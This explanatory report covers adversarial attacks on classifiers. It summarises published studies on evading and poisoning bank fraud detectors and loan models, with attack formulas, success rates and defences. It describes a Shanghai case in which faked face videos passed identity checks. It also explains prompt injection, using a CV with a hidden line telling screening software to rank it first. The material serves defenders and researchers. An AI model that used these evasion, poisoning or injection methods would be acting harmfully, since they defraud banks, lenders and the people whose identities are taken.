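# Fraud, misdiagnosis and wrong automated decisions caused by manipulating AI classifiers

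## How an automated classifier decides, and what it means to manipulate one

A classifier is a model that sorts an input into a category, usually by giving it a score and checking whether the score passes a threshold. Banks use classifiers on card payments, insurers on claims, hospitals on scans and employers on job applications. Other people supply these inputs, and some of them gain from a wrong decision. They may alter a payment, a photograph or a document until the software accepts it. Sometimes a third party alters the input, for example by tampering with a patient's scan.

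Researchers call the study of this problem adversarial machine learning. The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), traces the idea back to 1988 and to papers from 2004 on getting messages past the simple models in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks as well. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It now changes monthly, and banks including JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group have contributed to it (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

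### One payment, from input to log entry

In an invented example, someone uses a Belgian cardholder's number at 02:14 to buy headphones for €240 from a shop in Portugal, on a phone the bank has never seen before. The bank receives the amount, the kind of shop, the country, the time and the device as input fields. It then computes more fields from the account's history, such as the customer's average payment over the past month. As Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, fraud detection usually relies on such combined fields because the same purchase can be ordinary for one customer and very odd for another.

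The model has learned from many past payments, each labelled "fraud" or "genuine". It uses the fields of the new payment to compute a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.048. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies, about 48 in every 1,000 payments with this score are fraudulent. The score is above the bank's threshold of 0.02, so the system declines the payment without human involvement.

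The system then writes an entry in its decision log, the stored record of an automated decision. For the headphones the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 02:14:07 | When the request reached the model |
| Account | A-58213 | Whose card it was, under an internal number |
| Input fields, as received | €240.00; electronics; Portugal; new device | What the shop and the phone sent |
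| Input fields, computed | 30-day average payment €38; last foreign payment 7 months ago | What the bank worked out from the account's history |
| Model version | 4.2 | Which model scored the payment, and so which threshold applied |
| Score | 0.048 | The model's output |
| Outcome | Declined | What the system did |

The table has no row for the ground truth, meaning whether the payment was really fraudulent. Nobody at the bank knows this at 02:14. If the system had accepted the payment, the cardholder might have disputed it some weeks later, and the bank would have found out. After a refusal, the bank may never find out unless the cardholder calls from Lisbon to complain.

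### Two kinds of error, and where the threshold goes

A classifier of this sort can err by accepting a bad case (a false negative) or rejecting a good one (a false positive). Lowering the threshold stops more fraud but also turns away more honest customers.

A threshold of 0.5 looks like the natural choice, since it amounts to declining whatever is more likely fraudulent than not. For payments it would be a poor one, and a little arithmetic explains why. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the bank's loss if it accepts a fraud, and *c* the cost of refusing a genuine payment (the lost fee, the phone call, some ill will). Declining is the cheaper choice when

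*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If the loss is €240 and wrongly refusing a customer costs €5, the threshold is 5/245, or about 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 would make sense only if the two errors cost the same.

The rarity of fraud adds to this. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the combination in the headphones case (at night, abroad, on a new phone) is fifty times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds of fraud from 1:999 to 50:999, which gives the score of 0.048. Few patterns are a thousand times as common among frauds, which is roughly what a score of 0.5 would require. Most frauds therefore score far below 0.5, and a system with its threshold there would let nearly all of them pass while being right about more than 99.9% of payments.

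The following figures are invented but plausible. Out of a million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent. A threshold of 0.5 stops 100 of them and 50 genuine payments, and the 900 missed frauds cost the bank €216,000. A threshold of 0.02 stops 700 frauds and 7,000 genuine payments. The missed frauds then cost €72,000 and the refusals €35,000, about half the previous total. But ten in eleven of the refused payments are genuine, so the bank can't simply keep lowering the threshold until no fraud gets through. Some scores will always fall below the threshold, and a fraudster who can lower a payment's score from 0.048 to 0.015 gets it approved.

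Lunghi and colleagues distinguish attackers who exploit false negatives, to do something the system should not allow, from those who cause false positives until the service becomes useless to ordinary customers. Fraudsters nearly always want false negatives. In medicine, which error occurs matters less than who it harms, since a missed tumour and a false diagnosis of one both harm the patient.

### The vocabulary of manipulation

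An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately shaped so that a model misjudges it, in the submitter's favour or to someone's harm. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraudulent transaction that a detector classifies as legitimate when the amount is changed from 100 euros to 101.

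They also give the formal definition that the research literature inherited from work on images. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input and *y* its true category. Then *x*′ is an adversarial version of *x* if

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*,

where the first condition keeps the distance between the two inputs below some small number ε, and the second says the classifier gets the altered one wrong. For photographs this works well, because a tiny change to every pixel leaves a picture that a person would call the same. It fits payments and loan applications badly. Changing "unemployed" to "employed" alters a single field, which is a small distance by one common measure, yet it describes a different applicant. Tables of data also come with rules that pictures lack: a date of birth stays fixed, an age has to be a plausible whole number, a total has to equal the sum of its parts. An alteration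 that breaks those rules may fail an ordinary validity check before any model sees it. In fraud detection the attacker has less freedom still, because many of the fields summarise what the real cardholder did last month.

Evasion means changing the input at the time of decision so that the model misjudges it, without changing the model. The thief in the example would be using evasion if they bought the headphones at noon, from a shop the cardholder often visits, to lower the score. Feed injection, in which a fraudster supplies prepared video to an identity check in place of what the camera sees, is also evasion.

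Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from so that it later makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. For example, a fraud ring that gets its own thefts into the training data as "genuine" payments teaches the next version of the model to accept them. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks difficult in practice because they require some control over training, but they list real ones. Attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that pools judgements about malicious files, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it. Both systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. Payment systems are harder to poison. Lunghi and colleagues point out that the training data is generally not available online, and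 that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the enormous number a bank processes each day.

Prompt injection targets language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The attacker places instructions in material the model reads, so that it follows them instead of doing its task. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening software to rank it first. This can work because the model receives both the employer's instructions and the applicant's document as text through the same channel, and nothing in its design firmly separates them.

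The remaining two terms describe how an attacker prepares. A surrogate model is one that the attacker trains to imitate the target and uses to test changes before submitting them. For example, a fraudster with old payment records could train a fraud detector and practise on it. This practice is useful because of transfer, which means that an adversarial input made against one model often fools another. A doctored image that gets past the attacker's own model may therefore get past the hospital's too.

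NIST and MITRE cover the same topics in slightly different terms. MITRE also adds a maturity label, which rises from Feasible to Demonstrated to Realized, so that defenders can tell emerging threats from mature ones.

| Term | In Vassilev and colleagues | In MITRE | MITRE's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Adversarial example | Adversarial data | Realized |
| Evasion | Evasion attack | Evade AI Model | Realized |
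| Poisoning | Poisoning attack | Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection | Realized |
| Surrogate model | Substitute or surrogate model | Proxy AI model | Demonstrated |
| Transfer | Transferability | Black-Box Transfer | Demonstrated |

MITRE's narrower entries are more informative than its broad ones. It gives its top label, Realized, to manual modification, in which a person changes an input by hand through trial and error. The mathematically optimised methods that fill the academic literature get only the middle label, Demonstrated. Similarly, direct prompt injection, typed in by the user, is labelled Realized, while indirect prompt injection, which arrives inside a document or web page, is labelled Demonstrated.

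### What the attacker knows

How someone goes about an attack depends mostly on what they know of the model. An attacker with complete knowledge, such as an insider or a thief who has copied the model, has what the literature calls white-box access. They can treat the attack as a problem in optimisation. Write *s* for the model's score, *t* for the threshold and δ for the change to the input. The attacker looks for

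the smallest δ such that *s*(*x* + δ) < *t*, with *x* + δ still a valid input.

Attackers who know the model's internal numbers can calculate which field to change, and in which direction, to lower the score fastest. Vassilev and colleagues call the assumption that attackers have complete knowledge very strong, and say that researchers use it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

An attacker who can only submit inputs to the model and see the results is in a weaker position but can still manipulate it. If the system returns a score, they can estimate the same directions of change by trying small variations. If it returns only "accepted" or "declined", they can still trace the boundary between the two. The number of queries needed has fallen over the years, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000.

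An attacker can easily send a thousand queries to an online service that labels pictures, but querying a bank's fraud detector is harder. Lunghi and colleagues describe a fraudster who first compromises a number of cards, then makes test transactions with them to learn what the detector classifies as genuine. The bank blocks some of the cards along the way, so the method works only for someone with enough cards to lose some, and the researchers expect it to succeed mainly against detectors that are behind the state of the art. Payments also arrive in a stream, so the fraudster must commit to each one as it happens and cannot take it back, a restriction that most published attacks ignore.

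An attacker who knows nothing about the model and cannot test against it can train a surrogate on similar data and rely on transfer, meaning that inputs altered to fool the surrogate may also fool the target. Dyrmishi and colleagues measure how well this works by the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. The attacker can also skip the modelling and imitate ordinary cases, for example by making a theft look like normal shopping. This is crude, but it needs no mathematics, only a fair idea of what normal customers do.

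The usual terms blur the last two positions, since "black-box" covers both attackers who can query the classifier and those who cannot. "Grey-box" covers everyone between black-box and complete knowledge, such as someone who knows what type of model a lender uses but not its settings. Insiders and former employees probably belong in this category more often than in the white-box one. An applicant who has read the vendor's brochure may also be a grey-box attacker.

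### Manipulation and ordinary error

Classifiers make many mistakes without being manipulated. Manipulation means that someone shaped the input in order to get the wrong judgement. When the bank refuses a payment from the customer on holiday in Portugal, that is a false positive that no one arranged. A thief who uses a stolen card carelessly and happens to score 0.015 benefits from a false negative without having manipulated anything. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws, including inaccuracy, out of their taxonomy. The score and the outcome can be the same with or without manipulation, which is one reason why a log entry is seldom enough to tell which occurred.

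It is less clear whether an input is adversarial when it contains a plain lie. If an applicant gets a loan by inventing a salary, the model has correctly judged the person described in the application. Under the strict research definition, the application is not an adversarial input, because it describes a better risk, but under the wider definition it is, because the lender has misjudged the real applicant. The wider definition suits fraud better, since lenders lose money on real applicants, though it also counts some ordinary lying as manipulation of a classifier.

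A forged letter that persuades one bank clerk may not persuade the next, but a fixed model typically gives the same score to the same input every time, whoever submits it. A vendor may sell that model to hundreds of customers. MITRE notes that systems built on the same model share its vulnerabilities, and that an attacker can verify a trick once and then use it against many copies. The attacker may be able to develop the trick on a different model, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. Researchers have made single patterns that, when added to most images, cause networks of several designs to misclassify them.

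Repeating a trick has limits, which vary by application. A trick against a fraud detector may fail on the next card, because the computed fields come from a different person's history. It may also fail at another bank with a lower threshold, or after the vendor retrains the model. Document and image checks have less of this protection, because the submitter supplies the whole input and little or nothing in it depends on the past. Training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels makes it harder to fool, but usually less accurate on honest cases. Vassilev and colleagues still describe building a model that resists evasion without that loss as an open problem.

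## Altered payments and loan applications that fraud detectors accept

Attack methods from image research must be adapted to work on financial records. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony (2021) tested three of these methods and got no altered loan applications accepted until they corrected an assumption about the decision threshold. They made three further changes so that the altered applications were believable. They then tested altered fraud cases on a detector in commercial use, which researchers seldom get to do.

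### Altered loan applications in the Sony study

The attacker's goal here is narrower than the general definition of an adversarial input, because only a fraud that passes as genuine counts. Starting from a real fraud *x* that the detector catches, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

*s*(*x*) > *t* but *s*(*x* + δ) ≤ *t*,

where *s* is the detector's score and *t* its threshold. Keeping δ small is a secondary aim, and it matters because many fraud systems send risky cases to a person. Cartella and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training data and can build a surrogate model from it, but does not know how the real model works.

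Their example uses the German Credit Dataset, a public set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 fields each. The lender had rejected 300 of them as too risky, and the researchers treated these as frauds, although the data don't show whether any applicant lied. The detector consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, a common design for financial records in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught 38% of the risky applications. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.192, which raised the share to 95% but cut overall accuracy from 76% to 60%. Among applications not used to train it, the detector correctly rejected 82, and the researchers used these for the attacks.

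All three methods had a threshold of 0.5 built in. They treated an application as accepted once it scored below 0.5, while the detector went on rejecting everything above 0.192, so the success rate was zero. Two of the methods work backwards from a record the detector already accepts, moving it towards the original for as long as the detector still accepts it. For these, supplying the right threshold was enough. The remaining method estimates which changes lower the score, and tries to minimise the distance from the original plus a penalty for failure. Its standard penalty, max(log *s* − log(1 − *s*), 0), already falls to zero at a score of 0.5. The researchers replaced it with

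max(*s* − *t*, 0),

which reaches zero only at the real threshold. All three methods then succeeded on all 82 applications.

However, 87% of the altered values in one method's output were impossible, such as a fraction in a yes-or-no field or a negative count. In the other two methods' outputs, 48% and 1.6% were impossible. The researchers therefore added a correction that rounds numbers and makes each category field hold exactly one category. They also froze the fields that an applicant cannot edit, such as the total a customer has borrowed in the past, which comes from the lender's own records. In the German data they froze credit history, personal status and sex, guarantors, and age.

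The last adaptation concerns the person who may read the application. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would look at ten of the 20 fields, including the purpose and the amount of the loan. They then changed the measure of distance so that altering those fields costs more. Each field's change is multiplied by a weight

*w* = α*h* + β[(1 − *h*)(1 − *v*) + *hv*],

where *h* is 1 if reviewers check the field and 0 if they don't, *v* is the field's importance to the model on a scale from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants. Suppose both constants are 0.5. A checked field with an importance of 0.9 then gets a weight of 0.95, and an unchecked field of the same importance gets 0.05. The method can move the unchecked field nineteen times as far for the same cost, so it prefers fields that sway the model and that nobody reads.

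For one method, this cut the number of checked fields altered across the 82 applications from 592 to 214, or from about seven per application to fewer than three. The totals for the other two methods fell less, from 554 to 465 and from 159 to 133. Freezing the uneditable fields changed these totals only slightly, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

That figure is based on the generous assumption that applicants can change sixteen fields, though a lender could ask for proof of some of them. Some changes would also be honest. For example, an applicant who asks for a smaller loan may well deserve a better score.

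### One field changed

In the study's clearest example, the method changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, from code A12 to code A14. This lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the threshold of 0.192, so the decision changed from rejection to acceptance.

The paper does not explain the codes. In the dataset's documentation, A12 means a checking account holding between 0 and 200 Deutsche Mark, and A14 means no checking account. So an applicant with a nearly empty account became acceptable by claiming not to have one. The model has only learned which answers went with good loans in the past, so it can produce counterintuitive results like this one. Applicants without an account presumably repaid more often in this data, perhaps because they banked elsewhere.

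The original application was only 0.083 above the threshold, and a worse one would have needed more changes. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would have accepted the original unchanged. The attack also works only if nobody checks the false answer. The lender could check it with one lookup if the field refers to accounts at its own bank, but may have no easy way to do so if the field refers to accounts anywhere.

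### Forty-four altered frauds in a live system

The German data came with no working system to attack, so Cartella and colleagues repeated the process on a fraud detector in production use. They disclose nothing about its owner or purpose, to avoid helping criminals. They built a surrogate model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted these to the real system.

The real system gave 35 of the 44 altered transactions (80%) a lower risk score than the originals. It automatically accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without human review.

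Most of the altered frauds therefore received lower fraud scores, but few scored low enough to be accepted. The surrogate's threshold was only a guess at the real one, and the researchers planned to aim for lower scores next time. With only 44 altered frauds, six acceptances are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 6% and 27%. The paper does not report how many of the 44 the system would have accepted unaltered, so the gain from the alterations is hard to measure. It records no loss from the test.

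### Bank transfers shaped to fit the victim

A fraudster who takes over a bank account controls far less of the detector's input than a loan applicant does. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, Politecnico di Milano, 2020) studies this case. The bank computes most input fields from the customer's history, so an attack method may generate a record that no transfer could produce, such as one where the past day's total exceeds the past week's.

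The researchers tested standard attack methods, assuming an insider could enter the computed fields directly. The best method fooled the researchers' own neural network 99.3% of the time. At most 16.1% of the altered frauds also fooled a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, even though it was trained on the same data as the neural network.

One attack designed to get past fraud detectors alters only the amount and time of a transfer. It requires about a month of the victim's past transactions, which malware on the victim's device could collect. The attacker trains a surrogate fraud detector on bank data from another source, generates possible transfers that fit the victim's habits, and submits only those the surrogate accepts.

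The researchers used real transfers from a large banking group, about 549,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15, covering more than 50,000 customers in each period. The bank's experts had removed every known fraud, and the researchers added synthetic ones, modelled on common schemes, until frauds made up about 1% of the total. They tested six detectors, including Banksealer, which the bank was using. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of transfers, about as many as a bank's staff can inspect.

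The paper's headline result is that between 60% and 100% of the attack's transfers got through, depending heavily on the detector. Some detectors missed many frauds even without the attack. The table shows the share of synthetic frauds each detector missed, both for ordinary frauds and for frauds shaped by an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. The attacker tried three plans, which differed in the number and size of transfers per victim.

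| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | 20 transfers of €2,500 | 10 of €10,000 | 5 of €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 60% | 62% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 6.4% | 80% | 84% | 87% |
| Active learning (analysts' feedback retrains the model) | 10.3% | 54% | 71% | 84% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the fields) | 53.8% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
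| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95% | 81% | 75% |

The comparison is rough because the ordinary and shaped frauds differ in size and number. Banksealer's results are almost no help in judging the attack, because it missed most frauds anyway. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated transfers from abroad as suspicious. The random forest's results are more informative, because it caught nearly all the ordinary frauds but missed about three in five of the shaped ones.

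Even so, the random forest flagged at least one transfer for 93%, 84% and 68% of the victims under the three plans, so a fraudster who attempts several transfers from one account will probably be detected. Carminati and colleagues call the attack very inconvenient for a real criminal, both for this reason and because banks guard the data needed to train a surrogate model. The paper's euro totals, up to €16 million for an uninformed attacker, include every accepted transfer, even those from accounts where the detector had flagged another one.

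Partial knowledge of the detector helped attackers little. The evasion rate against the neural network was 85%, 89% and 88% for the uninformed attacker, and 88%, 85% and 93% for one who knew which fields the bank computes. Having the bank's own training data did not help much either. The lowest rate in the paper, 45%, comes from an attacker who had that data and faced the active-learning detector. Only complete knowledge made a clear difference. An insider with a copy of the detector got every submitted transfer through. Even then, the bank's choice of model affected the worst loss, which was €23.2 million with logistic regression and €7.7 million with the random forest.

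### Poisoning a detector through its own updates

If a bank accepts a fraudulent payment and never discovers the fraud, it records the payment as genuine in the data used for the detector's next update. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), from the same Milan group, presents a poisoning attack that exploits this error, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the training data or its labels.

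In the simulation, a fraudster steals from 30 customers over two months while the bank retrains its detector every week or every two weeks. The fraudster starts with modest transfers and makes larger ones if the detector accepts them. If the detector flags a transfer, the bank protects that customer and the fraudster can't take any more of the customer's money. The legitimate transfers were again real ones from an Italian bank, and the frauds were mostly synthetic, though the later dataset included a small number of real ones.

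An attacker with little or no knowledge of the detector stole between about €42,000 and €388,000 on average, depending on the detector and how greedy the attacker was. The bank eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, but often only after days or weeks. Against the worst detectors, the amount stolen roughly doubled each week. An attacker with complete knowledge went undetected and stole up to €1.03 million.

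In the simulation, the accepted frauds made up only one or two in every 10,000 transactions when the attacker had limited knowledge. That was enough because the attacker only needed to change how the detector treats 30 people. This qualifies the view of Lunghi and colleagues that fraudsters could hardly inject enough transactions to affect a bank's training data. Some of the effect may not strictly be poisoning. Once a customer has paid an unfamiliar account several times, that account is no longer new and the customer's average payment is higher, so the computed fields are less suspicious even if the model has not changed. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave similar results, which fits this explanation.

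Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence. The bank takes some genuine transfers, keeps their amount and time, and changes details that a thief could not easily match, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. It then finds the altered transfers that its current detector would accept, labels them as fraud and includes them in the next training run. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this stopped the theft almost completely when the detector used gradient-boosted trees, and cut the sum stolen by 71% to 100% when it used a random forest. The defence helped the active-learning detector least, and in one configuration the thief took 32% more than without the defence. Against an attacker with complete knowledge, it reduced losses by 18% to 84%.

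The defence increased false alarms by between 13% and 83%. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine transfers would flag between 5.7% and 9.1% with the defence added. Even without it, these detectors raised between four and eight false alarms for every fraud they caught. The comparison also somewhat favours the defender, because the artificial frauds copy the general approach of the attack they are meant to stop. Two more generic defences, one that removes unusual records from the training data and one borrowed from image classification, did not consistently help. The researchers had expected this, because the attacker's transfers are designed to look typical.

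### Stolen cards and hidden histories

Card fraud limits an attacker more than loan fraud or account takeover does. A thief with a stolen card number usually has no access to the cardholder's history, so the thief can't use the Milan attack without also infecting the victim's device. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues list further obstacles that standard attacks ignore. Some of the detector's inputs depend on information hidden from both the customer and the thief, such as how many frauds a shop's card terminal has had in recent days. The bank also keeps updating its detector, so what a thief learns may soon be out of date. The bank's automatic checks limit how often anyone can try a card. Acceptance is ambiguous feedback, because an investigator may review the payment later and block the card. A thief with unlimited cards could avoid most of these obstacles by using each card once,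 but nobody has worked out how many cards would be enough.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group in Brussels and Athens, presents an attack designed around some of these limits. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards it receives. Here an action is a choice of values for the fields the thief controls, such as the amount, and the reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it doesn't. The program has no access to the cardholder's history and needs no training data. It learns by attempting real fraudulent payments, and the thief may lose the use of a card each time one is refused.

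The attack was tested on a neural network and a random forest, each paired with a rule that rejects extreme values. The tests used simulated card payments where the thief could not influence any history-based field. Without an attack, the neural network missed 19% of frauds and the random forest missed 18%. The attack succeeded in 79% of its first 300 attempts against the neural network and in 97% of the first 4,000. Against the random forest, it succeeded in 24% of the first 300 and 28% of the first 4,000. Imitating genuine payments worked about as well against the random forest, at 26%.

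The neural network failed badly and the random forest hardly at all, even though they were equally good at catching ordinary fraud. If the bank blocked the card after every refusal, the thief would have lost roughly 63 cards in the first 300 attempts against the network and 228 against the forest. The forest did worse on real card payments from 2013, where the researchers had to choose at random which of the anonymised fields the attacker could control. When the attacker knew a quarter of the fields but could not change them, and could not see another half, 64% of attempts against the forest succeeded.

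The experiment is easier for the attacker than real life in two ways. The program learns immediately whether each payment succeeded, without the delayed investigations that the 2023 paper stressed. The researchers also balanced the data between fraudulent and genuine payments, so fraud was more common in the detectors' training data than in a bank's.

The paper also disagrees with the Sony researchers' view that the changes have to be inconspicuous to people. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues argue that investigators see only the few payments the software flags. This is a good argument for card payments, and the six altered frauds in the Sony test were accepted without human review. But loans are larger and slower, and a loan officer may read an application that the model scores well. An attacker who expects that has reason not to alter the salary or the loan amount.

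In another laboratory attack, *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used full access to a logistic regression model's parameters, which a thief would be unlikely to have. The data were the same 2013 European card payments, of which 492 out of 284,807 were fraudulent. The attack cut the share of frauds the model caught from 92% to 56%, or from about 90 to about 55 of the roughly 98 frauds in the test set.

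In the published example, the attack shifted nearly every field by 2.2 up or down. A thief could easily change the time and the amount this way, by paying 2.2 seconds later and spending 17.53 instead of 19.73. The other 28 fields are harder to change because the publishers of the data, to protect customers, had replaced the original fields with mathematical blends of them. A thief can't adjust a blend directly. Any change to the payment would alter several blends at once, and there may be no real payment that changes all 28 by the required amounts.

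Fok and colleagues then gave the altered payments to a random forest and report that the attack remained effective. The forest was trained on the same dataset, which makes transfer easier. In the Milan test, under similar conditions, the transfer rate from a neural network to a random forest was at most 16.1%.

### Counting only the records that could exist

The results of an attack depend heavily on whether the altered records could exist. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, measures this effect by running the same attacks on the same models under three protocols. Protocol A lets the attack change any field in any way. Protocol B takes the output of Protocol A and discards every record that breaks a rule, such as one whose card type is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Protocol C applies the rules during the attack, repairing the record after every step. Version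 C1 only makes repairs, while C2 also freezes the fields an attacker could not edit.

The loan data come from Lending Club, a US lending platform, and include a rule that shows the difference well. The monthly instalment follows from the amount borrowed *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *n*:

instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1).

The monthly instalment on a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month is $332.14. If an attack changes only the instalment, lowering it to $320, the resulting loan is impossible and Protocol B discards it. Protocol C recalculates the instalment after each step, so the record stays valid and the attack can continue.

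The table gives the number of valid records whose prediction changed, averaged over three runs. In each run, the attack had full access to the internal values of the neural network it targeted.

| Data | Invalid records removed afterwards (B) | Rules applied during the attack (C1) | Rules applied and uneditable fields frozen (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans, 20% defaulted | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
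| IEEE-CIS online payments, 3.5% fraudulent | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments, 0.6% fraudulent | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A tester using Protocol B would find 3.7 valid successes against the loan model and might conclude that the model was safe. An attacker who followed the rules from the start would have 2,832.3, about one in ten of the loans in the test set. Protocol B measures how clumsy an attack is, and Zeng and colleagues warn against using it to measure the model's strength.

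Limiting the attacker to editable fields had opposite effects on the loan data and the IEEE-CIS payments. On the loans, it raised the count of successful attacks from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. About the same number of predictions changed with and without the limit, but without it (C1) more than a quarter of the changes broke some other rule, which freezing the uneditable fields prevented. The borrower still controlled the amount, income, purpose and term, and those were enough to change the model's prediction. On IEEE-CIS, the same limit cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3, because the payer cannot change the fields that mattered to the model. A bank's detector is therefore harder to manipulate, whatever its design, if it relies on information the customer does not supply.

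The benchmark counts any changed prediction as a "flip", so the 2,832.3 figure covers both good loans that the model newly predicted would default and bad loans that it newly accepted. The Lending Club data also concern default, which does not necessarily involve deception. The attack had a statistical limit of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation per numerical field, with no estimate of what each change would cost a criminal.

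Zeng and colleagues compared three defences using a score for how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of bad cases, which is 0.20 in the loan data. The attacks followed version C2, except on the anonymised European card payments, which have no usable rules.

| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Three models combined |
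|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training, which uses altered records with their correct labels, was the best defence for the neural network on the three datasets with rules. It helped most on the loans, where the attack had pushed the score well below random ranking and the training restored it to its normal level. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were not much larger than the variation between runs. The test also favoured this defence because the model was attacked with the same method it had trained against. Lunghi and colleagues point out that such training typically gives little protection against other kinds of change.

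Input validation, which pulled extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average, never helped and did considerable harm on Sparkov. The lack of benefit is unsurprising, since an attack that moves each value by a tenth of a standard deviation seldom produces an extreme one. Combining a neural network, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression worked well on the European payments but very badly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, so a bank couldn't rely on it.

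The choice of test can change which model looks best. Under an attack that only queries the model, the neural network scored best on IEEE-CIS in Protocol A and worst in Protocol B, while gradient-boosted trees did the reverse. A bank that picked its detector from one of these rankings could end up with the weaker model.

### Card-fraud losses

Global losses from card fraud reached $33.41 billion in 2024, according to figures that Zeng and colleagues cite. None of these studies reports how much of that loss comes from adversarial inputs, or shows that criminals use algorithms to make them. Most of the money in the experiments was hypothetical. Banks would also have trouble estimating the share from their own records, because they often learn late, or never, that a payment they accepted was fraudulent.

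Earlier research, which Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues cite in support of their assumptions, suggests that the cardholder's past behaviour has little influence on how most fraudsters first use a newly stolen card. A thief who ignored that history would do poorly against a detector that depends on it, but most detectors miss some frauds, so a thief with enough cards may still get enough payments through.

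Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that ignores the threat may be defenceless when someone finds an effective attack, while one that overrates it constantly raises false alarms and misses ordinary frauds that a more accurate model would catch. On the Milan figures, overrating the threat could put up to 83% more honest customers under suspicion, to stop an attack that no one has yet documented outside a test.

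## Fake faces that pass remote identity checks

Courts have convicted several people for using fake faces to pass identity checks, whereas nobody has shown that criminals use algorithms to shape payments. In the best-known case, a government system in Shanghai accepted prepared videos of other people's faces, and fraudsters issued false invoices for more than 500 million yuan. Later accounts say the fraudsters collected that sum, but prosecutors never alleged this.

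Banks, tax offices and other organisations use remote identity checks to verify people without meeting them. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video, and software usually decides within minutes. Anyone who passes as somebody else can open an account or register a company in that person's name.

### The three steps of a remote check

First, software reads the name, number and date of birth from the picture of the document and looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong typeface.

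Second, it compares the face on the document with the face in the selfie. The software converts each picture into a list of a few hundred numbers, in such a way that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the two lists, each scaled to length 1, their similarity is

*s*(*a*, *b*) = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ,

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for most pairs of unrelated people. The check accepts the pair if *s* is at or above a threshold. A high score therefore leads to acceptance, whereas in a fraud detector it leads to refusal. The threshold has to leave room for ageing, glasses and bad light, because people rarely look exactly like their passport photos.

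A thief who holds a printed photo of the cardholder up to the camera would pass the face match, since the photo shows the cardholder's face. The third step, the liveness check, is meant to stop this. It is another classifier, which estimates whether a living person is in front of the camera. Some liveness checks require the applicant to nod, blink or turn their head. Others require no action and examine the image for the texture of paper or the glare of a screen.

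### The Shanghai tax-invoice case

The Shanghai group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market, according to the *South China Morning Post* article *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which drew on a 2021 article in the state-run *Xinhua Daily Telegraph*. The group then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the people nodding, shaking their heads, blinking and opening their mouths, the kinds of movement that liveness checks require.

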